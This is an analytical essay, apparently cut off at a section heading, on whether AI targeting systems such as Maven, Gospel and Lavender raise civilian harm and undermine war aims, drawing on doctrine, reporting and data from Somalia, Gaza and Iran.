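# Can AI targeting win strikes and lose wars? Civilian-harm backlash and the objectives of military AI

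## The claim and the terms it uses

Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence to help choose what to attack. Software sifts drone video, phone records and satellite images, and picks out and ranks possible targets. A person then approves or rejects each strike, so militaries call the software a decision-support system. Militaries value its speed, but some critics argue that speed can work against the purpose of the war, because a militarily successful strike may still turn a population, an ally or a foreign government against the side that carried it out.

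An invented case illustrates the worry. An army fighting insurgents locates a commander who has organised dozens of roadside bombings. The identification is correct, the lawyers agree that the strike is lawful, and the bomb hits the right house. It kills the commander and four people next door, and the army logs the strike as a success. Shopkeepers in the district had been phoning the army for two years to report buried bombs, but after the funerals they stop calling. Within a week the insurgents have a new commander, and patrols start driving over bombs that someone would previously have reported.

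Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, starts with a similar strike, on a senior commander in a crowded neighbourhood. Summers notes that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser judges whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser judges whether it should. No fixed rule settles the second question. A lawful strike can anger a third party whose support a peace settlement needs, split a coalition, or lose the help of a community the army relies on for information.

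### Tactics, strategy and tips

Tactics is the use of forces in a fight, and strategy is the use of fights to reach the war's political aim, such as a stable government or a deterred enemy. Killing the commander was a tactical result. Tactical metrics measure such results, such as targets found, strikes per day, minutes from detection to strike, and fighters killed. These numbers are available quickly, while strategic results can take years and people continue to dispute whether they have been achieved.

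In *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to tie every target causally to tactical, operational and strategic objectives. They warn that tactical targeting can do strategic damage by feeding enemy propaganda, killing civilians or weakening a coalition. NATO's equivalent doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, also defines targeting as the link between tactical actions and the strategic end state. It requires commanders to set targeting outcomes that are "observable, measurable, and achievable". This rule is sensible for a staff that has to report progress, but it favours outcomes that staff can count.

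The gap matters most in counterinsurgency, a campaign by a government and its allies against an armed group that lives among the population and depends on it. Insurgents wear no uniform and hold no front line, so finding them is harder than defeating them. Their neighbours often know who they are, and a tip is such information passed by a civilian to government or allied forces. The US Army and Marine Corps counterinsurgency manual, *FM 3-24/MCWP 3-33.5* (2006), compares forces without good intelligence to "blind boxers" who flail at opponents they cannot see. It describes a population in which one small minority backs the government, another backs the insurgents, and most people are uncommitted. Popular support brings intelligence, which makes operations accurate, and accurate operations produce more intelligence. The loop can also run in reverse, with lost support leading to less intelligence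 and less accurate operations.

*Small Wars, Big Data*, by Berman, Felter and Shapiro, describes wars against insurgents as struggles over people rather than territory, and puts civilians' information at the centre of its account. Both sides try to influence whether civilians share what they know. According to a review in Small Wars Journal, the book argues that insurgents gain the advantage if they can deter civilians from reporting on them. Civilians in a district may therefore stop giving the army information because they are angry at it or because they fear the insurgents.

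The manual's best-known warning is that an operation that kills five insurgents is counterproductive if the collateral damage leads to the recruitment of fifty more. The warning is conditional and its numbers are illustrative. The manual also accepts that counterinsurgents often have to kill extremist fighters, and that overwhelming force is sometimes necessary. Its 2014 replacement kept the principle as a general rule, which FAS, a US science-policy organisation, quoted when the manual was published: "do not create more enemies than you eliminate with your action". Bing West, a former US defence official, complained that the new edition neglected resolve and ferocity. FAS observed that continuing violence in Iraq and Afghanistan suggested the doctrine was either misconceived or impossible to carry out. US policy makes a similar but more general assumption. *Strengthening U.S. Military Operations*,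 a Department of War report to Congress on civilian protection, repeats the official position that protecting civilians is consistent with using force effectively. These documents show what armies have taught their officers, but they don't establish that the teaching is true.

### From detection to assessment

Militaries organise strikes in a targeting cycle. In the version that the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out, the commander first states objectives and priorities. Staff then develop and rank targets, match weapons or other means to them, and submit a list for approval. Units plan and carry out the attacks, and a final phase assesses the results. Within that cycle, forces handle fleeting targets through six quicker steps, which the invented case can illustrate:

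1. **Find.** A sensor or an intercepted call draws attention to a man who may be the commander.
2. **Fix.** Analysts turn more sensors on him to confirm who and where he is.
3. **Track.** A drone keeps him in view as he moves.
4. **Target.** Staff check the strike against the law and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval.
5. **Engage.** An aircraft drops the bomb.
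6. **Assess.** Analysts judge whether the bomb hit and what it destroyed.

Software can be used at almost every step of targeting. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional attack in which algorithms flag unusual truck traffic at a disused community centre, translate a text message sent from the site and give the phone's owner a risk score of seven out of ten. Seven is the threshold at which the system classes a person as an enemy fighter. An analyst then has three minutes to review the evidence. A person still decides, but based on material that the software has selected and summarised.

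Collateral damage is unintentional or incidental harm to people or objects that are not lawful targets. Staff estimate it before a strike, and commanders may set a civilian casualty cut-off. If the expected number of civilian deaths is above the cut-off, the strike needs higher approval or cannot go ahead. Using a guided bomb does not by itself keep civilian deaths low. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Noah Sylvia's 2024 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, distinguishes precision from discrimination. A precise weapon is likely to hit where the crew aims it, while a discriminate strike harms only the intended target. The bomb in the invented case was precise, and it killed four neighbours. An equally precise bomb could have killed the wrong man if the analysts had made a mistake at the second step.

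The last phase of the targeting cycle, assessment, matters most to the critics' argument. Under the US doctrine, it covers physical and functional damage to the target, the performance of the munition and collateral damage. It excludes all other "higher-order" effects, meaning consequences of consequences, such as the shopkeepers' silence. Planners should consider political effects beforehand, and a separate board reviews progress towards the commander's objectives. But that review is not closely tied to the record of any one strike, and according to the doctrine, higher-order effects may take longer than weeks or months to appear.

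This matters for software that learns. Sylvia argues that militaries should feed their assessments back into the models so that the same errors and biases don't recur. But if the assessments contain only damage reports, a model can get better at causing damage while learning nothing about lost tips. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, similarly told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the biggest risk lies less in whether a human or a machine decides than in whether anyone checks the effects afterwards.

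### Harm per strike and total harm

People who disagree about whether AI makes war safer for civilians are sometimes talking about different quantities. Harm per strike is the average number of civilian casualties in one strike. Total harm is that average multiplied by the number of strikes. A tool that identifies targets more accurately may lower the average, one that shortens the targeting cycle may raise the number of strikes, and many tools could do both.

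Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes a month and kills an average of one civilian per strike, or 100 a month. It then adopts a new system, and strikes rise to 300 a month while the average falls to 0.5. Harm per strike has halved, but total harm has risen to 150 deaths a month. When the average halves, total harm falls only if the number of strikes less than doubles.

The lower average does not necessarily mean that any strike became safer. The original 100 strikes might go ahead as before, killing 100 civilians, while the system adds 200 strikes on emptier places that kill another 50. The average is again 0.5 deaths per strike. An official could truthfully report that the average had fallen by 50 per cent, even though total civilian deaths had risen from 100 to 150.

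Which measure of civilian harm matters for the war depends on what people react to. Villagers may react to what happened in their own village, in which case the size and location of each incident matter. A national public or an allied parliament may react to the running total instead, and then reducing the average harm per strike does little to limit the backlash.

### The claim in five links

Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, gave a compact version of the criticism to O'Connor. Militaries use targeting systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, Feldstein argued, and the systems do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to strategic success. Feldstein was speaking of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, where the reactions that count come less from village informants than from governments and voters. A statement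 of the claim that covers both kinds of war needs five links:

1. Developers and commanders tune the system to tactical metrics.
2. This changes how many strikes occur and whom they hit.
3. Civilian harm changes as a result.
4. People, insurgents or governments respond.
5. The response outweighs the military gain.

Backlash here means any reaction to a strike that makes the striking side's aims harder to achieve, such as fewer intelligence tips, more attacks, more enemy recruits, or lost allies.

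Each link can fail even if the others hold. Nothing in the technology makes the first inevitable. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so do not get them, which implies that they could ask. Tuning the software may also change little. If aircraft, bombs or approvals limit the number of strikes, a longer list of targets may only lengthen the queue. A commander may also reject the software's proposals. Even if strikes increase, civilian harm could fall if better identification reduces the harm per strike by enough.

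How people respond to harm depends on what they know and whom they blame. Residents may hold the insurgents responsible for hiding among them, or may be too frightened to change what they do. Armies also believe that good preparation can soften the reaction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reprint an account of an attack in Afghanistan's Sami Ghar mountains in September 2003. Radio broadcasts first told friendly civilians to avoid activities in the area, a gunship then killed eight fighters, and teams followed with aid and medical help. The officers who wrote the account reported that the population's support grew, but they had no similar valley without an attack for comparison.

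Even a real response may be too small or brief to matter. If the strike in the invented case had stopped the bombing campaign for a year, the army might reasonably have accepted losing the phone calls.

The whole chain is also less likely to hold than any single link. If each of the five links had an 80 per cent chance of holding, and they were independent, the chain would have about one chance in three. The links are surely not independent, and no study has yet observed all five in a single campaign that used an AI system. The evidence for them is scattered across different wars, most of them fought before such software existed.

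The claim could be wrong while a closely related one is right. Insurgents might retaliate because an airstrike hit them, whether or not it hurt any civilians. More strikes would then still bring more attacks, but civilian harm would not be the mediator, the step through which strikes cause attacks. This difference matters greatly to anyone deciding what the software should optimise, because a system that spared civilians would do nothing to prevent those attacks.

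### Why correlation is weak evidence here

Suppose that in one year an army carries out two strikes in a calm district, where one civilian dies and insurgents attack ten times. In a violent district there are forty strikes, thirty civilian deaths and two hundred attacks. The district with more deaths also has more attacks, as we would expect if the claim were true. But the pattern would be the same if the deaths had no effect on anyone's behaviour, because the violent district has more insurgents, who both draw the strikes and mount the attacks. Statisticians call such a hidden common cause a confounder. Attacks may also lead to civilian deaths, since armies often strike in response.

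The distortion can also make bombing look more effective than it is. Commanders may strike most where informants are already talking and the insurgents are already losing, so attacks there would have fallen anyway. Researchers can compare districts with similar populations, terrain and past violence, but they can match them only on recorded information, which is unlikely to include an insurgent plan for a spring offensive.

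Personal experience has the same problem. A reviewer of *Small Wars, Big Data* in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security, describes two deployments in Afghanistan. On the first, civilians could give information only by walking up to the base gate in daylight. On the second, the unit concentrated on gathering tips, and its operations caught insurgent financiers and forgers. The reviewer plausibly credits the tips, but other things may also have changed between the deployments, and one officer can't tell from memory how much each change mattered.

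A natural experiment avoids this problem when something close to chance determines which places are struck. For example, low cloud might cancel planned strikes over some districts but not others. If the cloud is unrelated to how violent a district is, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, recorded or not, so the strikes probably caused a later difference in attacks. The reasoning fails if the cloud affects attacks in another way, for instance because the same storm washes out the roads that the insurgents use.

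Even a clean natural experiment measures only the effect of what chance varied. Cloud cover affects whether a strike takes place, so researchers can use it to estimate the effects of strikes, but not to tell whether civilian deaths cause those effects. To test that, they could, for example, compare similar bombs dropped on similar targets where only chance determined whether civilians were nearby.

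## What AI targeting systems are tuned to do

The claim first assumes that developers and commanders tune targeting software to tactical metrics. Several people set the objectives for this tuning, and their objectives may differ. An engineer trains a model to recognise trucks. An intelligence officer decides how confident the model must be before a truck goes on a target list, a commander wants the list cleared by morning, and officials in the capital decide which results justify next year's budget.

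No published document shows a single objective function, meaning one formula that the machine maximises, for the American or Israeli systems, though public criticism often assumes one. The public record consists of testimony, demonstrations, leaks and denials, which are enough to reconstruct the main steps and to see, in outline, who makes which decisions.

### Maven, from drone video to strike

The US system, Project Maven, is the better known. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) that it began in 2017, when analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video. He called the original problem, identifying threats in real time, "a single, urgent tactical challenge". *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that US forces had introduced the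 project's models in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

Most news reports now use "Maven" to mean Palantir's platform, the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the clearest account of how it works. Suppose an enemy crew parks a rocket launcher beside a farmhouse. Data about the site may reach the platform from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was feeding in data from 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles an object they were trained to recognise. Such detectors normally give each box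 a confidence score and leave boxes below some threshold off the screen. An analyst then checks whether the object has been labelled correctly.

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user then selects the launcher, and another algorithm ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it by constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensor feeds. The platform also helps to prioritize the targets themselves, according to three people cited in The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic*, but officials have not published the criteria.

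Language models came later. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, onto classified networks. Language models let users ask questions in ordinary words, summarise reports, draft courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections. In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use. By June the system was running a version of Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, according to Stanley's sworn testimony, reported in Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. If officials can bring in a different language model within months while the platform keeps doing the same job, the model probably doesn't determine the platform's purpose.

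On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the platform become a programme of record, which gives it a dedicated line in the defence budget. The contract ceiling had already risen from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). Bloomberg (2026) reported that Feinberg expects the new status to allow rigorous testing and clear accountability for performance.

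### Two accounts of Gospel and Lavender

Much less is certain about the Israeli systems. Press reports describe Gospel as software that recommends buildings and other sites to strike, and Lavender as software that scores people. Colonel Yoav, who led the AI centre of Israel's signals intelligence unit 8200, publicly described how such scoring works in a talk at Tel Aviv University about the May 2021 war in Gaza. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* quotes him as saying that his team takes known groups, maps their circle of personal contacts, calculates relevant features, ranks the results and determines thresholds. Intelligence officers then give feedback. He said digital methods had helped produce 200 new targets in ten days, a task that had at times taken almost a year.

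In the same talk, reported in Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, the colonel described a tool that locates "dangerous people" from a list of people already incriminated. The colonel said the tool did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks.

That resembles what journalists later reported about Lavender. According to Fortune (2024), the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported in April 2024 that the military used it to identify people for assassination. At one stage the system had identified 37,000 potential targets by their apparent links to Hamas, according to a Guardian report excerpted in the AI Incident Database. ThePrint reported that the investigation relied on six Israeli intelligence officials and that the tool had a known error rate of 10 per cent.

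The Israeli military rejects this description. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one, according to The Washington Times (2024). NZ Herald reported that an intelligence official said an officer must sign off on any recommendation from Gospel, and that the military maintained such tools had made a human-led process more accurate.

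Part of this dispute is about words. If a database holds a score for every person in it, a user can get a list by asking for everyone above a certain score. Whether the people on that list are "confirmed" operatives depends on what officers do next. The denial of prediction is harder to reconcile with the colonel's talk, unless the military had stopped using that tool or counts only an officer's final confirmation as identification. Noah Sylvia pointed out for RUSI that outsiders cannot settle the matter without full access to the systems.

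### Where the objective sits

Training adjusts a model to minimize its average loss, a number that measures how far its answers fall from the correct ones. For a yes-or-no question such as whether an object is a truck, a common loss is −ln(p) if it is a truck and −ln(1 − p) if it isn't, where p is the probability the model gave to "truck". With p at 0.9, the loss is 0.11 if the object is a truck and 2.30 if it isn't. The loss depends only on the label and the probability, so a truck full of rockets and a truck full of olives count the same if annotators labelled both as trucks.

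Manson reported that Maven's models learned from thousands of hours of drone footage. Neither the US nor the Israeli military has published the loss function it used, so we infer it from ordinary engineering practice. For Lavender, the inference is that developers rewarded resemblance to known members of armed groups.

Users choose the score at which the system lists someone as a fighter, and this cut-off can matter as much as the model. For example, a system might score 100,000 adults, of whom 5,000 are fighters. With a cut-off of seven out of ten, it would list 4,500 of the fighters and 1,900 civilians. Lowering the cut-off to six would add 300 fighters and 3,800 civilians. Civilians would then make up more than half the list, although the model had not changed.

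Any threshold implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Let a be the harm from wrongly listing a civilian and b the harm from missing a fighter. Listing a person who has probability p of being a fighter is worthwhile only if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, which means that p must exceed a / (a + b). An officer who considers a wrong listing nine times as bad as a miss should set the threshold at 90 per cent, and one who considers them equally bad should set it at 50 per cent. Lost tips could be counted in a. The colonel's talk establishes that Israeli staff set thresholds, but not which ones they chose or why, so any claim that commanders lowered the threshold to fill a list needs separate evidence.

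The workflow has its own objective, usually speed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, issued an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) built around the phrase "speed wins". He ordered monthly reports on "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" for seven flagship projects, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", without defining the term. Deployment velocity presumably means how fast software reaches the troops, not how fast bombs reach targets, and Maven is not one of the seven projects, so critics can easily read too much into the strategy. However, Hegseth said in a speech that the velocity metrics would become benchmarks for programmes across the department (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

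A numerical deadline for each strike is thus an inference, but officials clearly value shorter timelines. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In a 2021 Israeli book, a pseudonymous writer whom +972 identified as the commander of Unit 8200 wanted machines to relieve a "human bottleneck" in approving targets as well as finding them.

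The organisation's measures of success are the best documented of the four. Hegseth's strategy calls for metrics of AI usage and "mission impact", and makes future funding depend mainly on them. Usage is easy to count, but Hegseth did not define mission impact, which could mean anything from destroying trucks to ending a war. The strategy does not ignore strategic aims altogether, since one of its seven projects concerns deterrence.

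Officials' public claims are mostly about volume. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley summed up Operation Epic Fury, the air campaign against Iran, as 13,000 targets in 38 days and added, "That's using AI at scale." Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* gives Pentagon figures on Maven's use, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports how many older systems the software had replaced.

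| What officials or suppliers count | Published figure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Targets struck in Iran | 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day | Harper |
| Targets struck in one four-day stretch of the Iran war | 2,000 in 96 hours | Arab News |
| Targeting timelines | From days to seconds | Stanley |
| Time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East | From weeks to hours | Stanley |
| Staff in a targeting cell | About 20, against more than 2,000 in the Iraq war | CSIS |
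| Maven users | About 50,000 in January 2026, over 100,000 by September | Harper |
| Text processed by language models | About 20 billion tokens (word fragments) on a peak day | Breaking Defense |
| Older systems replaced | "Six, eight, ten" | Croxton |
| Detection accuracy | No number, but "often" better than any analyst alone | Stanley |

The speed claims cannot all describe the same thing. Cutting a task from one day to one second makes it 86,400 times faster, while cutting it from one week to one hour makes it 168 times faster. CSIS credits the platform with helping to hit ten times as many targets in the war's first 24 hours as was possible before it. The figures presumably refer to different steps, but nobody can compare them without definitions.

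It is also unclear how much the software increased the number of targets hit. That number also depends on an air force's aircraft, its bombs and the enemy's air defences, and there was no second campaign without Maven for comparison. The staffing figure comes from comparing exercises in 2023 and 2024 with a real war. Stanley's sworn statement about the 2,000 targets in 96 hours, which praised Grok's efficiency, came in a lawsuit that accuses xAI of running power turbines without permits. Stanley was giving evidence of xAI's value to the military, and had not been asked whether the strikes achieved their aims.

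None of this proves that commanders value only numbers, because officials choose figures to suit their audiences and an assessment of Iran's political intentions would probably be secret. Still, when Stanley told Harper's conference audience that his job now went beyond "tactical use cases", the gap he described was in supply chains for longer wars. Suppliers may adjust faster. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir was stressing civilian protection by November 2026, which suggests that what a company offers to optimise depends partly on what it expects its customers and their overseers to want.

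### What a detection score leaves out

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi reports that the survivor said he and the two friends killed beside him were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Whoever is right, an evaluator scoring the model would have counted the detection as correct, because there was a vehicle.

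An accuracy score compares the model's labels with the labels that people gave to the same images. It does not measure the intelligence question of who was in a targeted vehicle, or the strategic question of whether destroying the vehicle would advance the war's aim. Suppose software recognises an enemy's chief negotiator with 99 per cent confidence, in a war that the government hopes to end by a settlement. If the negotiator is the only person who can make the other side accept the settlement, better recognition makes it easier to carry out a strike that defeats the war's aim.

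An error rate can mislead even about how many people on a list are correctly identified. The 10 per cent reported for Lavender might mean that one in ten people on the list, about 3,700 of 37,000, did not belong there. Or it might mean that the system misclassified one in ten of everyone it scored, which could put far more civilians on the list. In the imaginary population above, the system with the cut-off at six classifies 94 per cent of people correctly, yet most of the people it lists are civilians.

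In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) distinguish efficiency, which means saving time and labour, from efficacy, which means achieving a wartime objective. They illustrate the difference with a Swiss watch that keeps time to a fraction of a second but is set three hours slow, and argue that armies drift towards efficiency because they can measure it. One of their examples is the teams of cultural specialists that the United States sent to Iraq and Afghanistan, whose knowledge did not fit the established channels. Commanders went back to surveillance and targeting. They also ask why so much targeting had not already defeated Russia's army or Hamas. This argument is weaker, because few people expect targeting to win such wars by itself.

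It is reasonable for a detector only to identify objects, because the targeting cycle assigns judgements about policy to commanders and their advisers. They need accuracy too, since hitting the wrong object rarely helps any strategy. But a count of correctly identified and destroyed objects should not replace their judgement. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets among the 13,000 targets. These categories describe the objects, but they do not show whether losing them changed what Iran's government was willing to do.

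### When a recommendation becomes a decision

Both militaries answer such worries by saying that a person approves the strike. How much protection this gives depends on how long the reviewer spends and what they can see. Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a digest of press coverage, says officials involved with Lavender reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each suggested target and called their approval a "rubber stamp". The Israeli military says it reviews targets carefully before striking.

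One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. At 20 minutes each, the same officer would need around six years. An army that wants the longer review must find far more reviewers or accept a much shorter list. A brief final check is less alarming if other analysts have already spent hours on the case, but we can't tell from the reported figure how often they had. The 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran call for the same caution, because planners had probably prepared many of them before the war.

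Besides time pressure, reviewers are subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without examining it critically. The work encourages this bias. If nine in ten recommendations are right, a reviewer who always agrees will usually be right, and further checking will rarely find an error. The reviewer also tends to see the evidence that the software has gathered to support its answer. In Airwars' fictional attack, the analyst cannot read the dialect of the intercepted message and must rely on a machine translation. With the three minutes running out, the analyst skips the rest of the file and confirms the score. Familiarity may add to the bias. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that AI tools become normal as they spread through a military, at the risk of sacrificing human consideration for speed.

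Stanley takes the opposite view of the partnership. He told an audience in Washington that people and machines both make mistakes, and that the best team combines fast processing with a human who applies context and legal judgement. This can work only if the human can catch the machine's errors. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers who catch eight errors in ten let 20 through, while hurried reviewers who catch one in ten let 90 through. In both cases, the paperwork would show that a person approved every strike.

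Software design can also reduce the human role in targeting. A former senior US defence official told DefenseScoop that a platform that comes up with targets for people to review differs greatly from one on which people do the targeting itself, and thought that Maven's new status could in theory move it towards the latter. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that Palantir's UK defence lead said the platform can adapt to however far a military wants to automate targeting, within legal bounds. A company representative described one example in which the platform sends the target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile.

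## Whether AI targeting has raised or lowered civilian deaths

No military has published records that show, for each strike, whether AI helped choose the target and who died. Researchers would need such records to learn whether AI targeting has raised or lowered civilian deaths overall. The public evidence consists of a before-and-after comparison from Somalia, reporting on Israel's rules in Gaza, and leaked findings about an American missile strike on a school in Iran.

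### Somalia before and after Maven

US forces began using Maven at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. By then they had been raiding and bombing insurgents in the country, chiefly the Islamist group al-Shabaab, for more than a decade. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. It uses records from Airwars, which compiles reports of civilian harm and has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. The averages below are calculated from the counts in *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Shabibi's article.

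| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians instead of 79. The rise in deaths per strike is less certain than the rise in total deaths. The published fractions imply that about nine strikes harmed civilians in the first period and at least 31 did in the second. With numbers this small, a difference this large would appear more than a quarter of the time even if both sets of strikes carried the same risk.

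The strike counts are uncertain too. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars can record other forces' strikes as American, and that this probably explains an apparent jump from 20 US strikes in 2022 to 47 in 2023. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths for which it considers the evidence fair or the US has confirmed responsibility, while US forces admit to five. US forces admitted to no civilian casualties for 2019, although internal documents obtained by The Intercept (2020) show that they tracked seven allegations, involving at least 18 dead or wounded civilians, in the first half of that year.

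A bigger problem for the comparison is that Maven was one of several changes. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era restrictions. Until then, officers had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the designation had made "a huge difference" to civilian casualties. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges all these changes.

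The timing of the rule change biases the comparison. The rules were loosened about nine months before Maven arrived, so the first period includes about fifteen months under strict rules and nine under loose ones, while the second falls entirely under loose rules. The second period would therefore probably look worse even if Maven had no effect. US Africa Command's declared strikes more than doubled in 2017, to 35, and most of those came before Maven.

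Comparing only the nine months from March 2017 with the two years after Maven arrived would largely remove the effect of the new rules, but would leave very few harmful strikes to count in the earlier period. A convincing test would need something like two similar bases, one of which received Maven first for reasons unrelated to the fighting. The researcher would also need to know which strikes had used Maven.

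The US military may not know whether AI targeting has raised or lowered civilian deaths. In February 2024 it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a Central Command official said Maven had helped to identify them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, and the military later sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a military spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI anywhere in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the AI-assisted strikes. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and says they do not examine the technology used to select targets.

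Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but the Somali data do not show that it increased harm either. Maven could have made each strike safer than it would otherwise have been while the looser rules made strikes more dangerous. Its early performance makes a large improvement unlikely, though. Manson reports that the first models' detection accuracy fell below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. They may have done better in Somalia, because developers first trained them on drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and Manson writes that mistakes there carried less operational risk.

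### Gaza's rules and its target lists

Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 was far larger, and journalists have learned more about the rules behind it. According to military figures published by +972, Israel struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. It struck between 5,266 and 6,231 in the 51-day war of 2014, so the daily rate roughly quadrupled. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 11,000 deaths by day 35, or 0.74 per target. A United Nations inquiry counted 2,251 Palestinian deaths in 2014, or about 0.4 per target. These averages are crude because they include fighters and people killed by ground forces, but they suggest that both the number of targets and the deaths per target rose.

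Software helps explain the first increase. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that the military had used up much of its prewar list of vetted targets within days and then relied heavily on AI to find more. Without the software, the bombing might have slowed once the list ran out.

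The army's rules on civilian risk help to explain the second. Intelligence officers told +972 and Local Call that in the first weeks of the war, the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative Lavender marked, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The New York Times found that an order issued on 7 October let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They sometimes accepted a risk to five civilians, and rarely to ten or more. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules changed after Hamas's attack but said it still followed the law.

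The cut-off of 20 was a maximum, and most strikes may have killed far fewer people. Still, these reports support the argument that permissive rules explain more of the harm than software does. Any list of targets, however an army compiles it, becomes deadlier when officers may accept 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter. The officers also described other human choices, such as bombing low-ranking men in their family homes and using unguided bombs on them to save expensive ones. Software contributed to the home bombings too, since one tool alerted officers when a targeted man had gone home.

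Blame for civilian deaths is hard to divide between rules and software because their effects multiply. Suppose an army has a list of 100 names and carries out one strike per name, killing one civilian per strike on average. Software then extends the list to 1,000 names, and new rules raise the average to ten deaths. Either change alone would raise the total from 100 deaths to 1,000, but together they raise it to 10,000. Of the 9,900 additional deaths, each change alone accounts for 900, and the other 8,100 occur only because the army made both. In this example, there is no good way to say which change caused most of the deaths, although reversing either one would prevent 9,000 of them.

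The proportion of civilians among Gaza's dead is also disputed. The health ministry had counted more than 67,000 deaths by the ceasefire of October 2025, but it does not separate fighters from civilians. The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that in May 2025 an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead, when the ministry's total was about 53,000. If everyone else was a civilian, civilians made up 83 per cent of the dead. The military disputed the figures and had claimed that it killed about 20,000 fighters, which would put the civilian share at 62 per cent. Neither percentage shows how many people died in strikes that software had recommended. According to Airwars, Israel has never officially accepted that it killed civilians in such strikes.

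### The school in Minab

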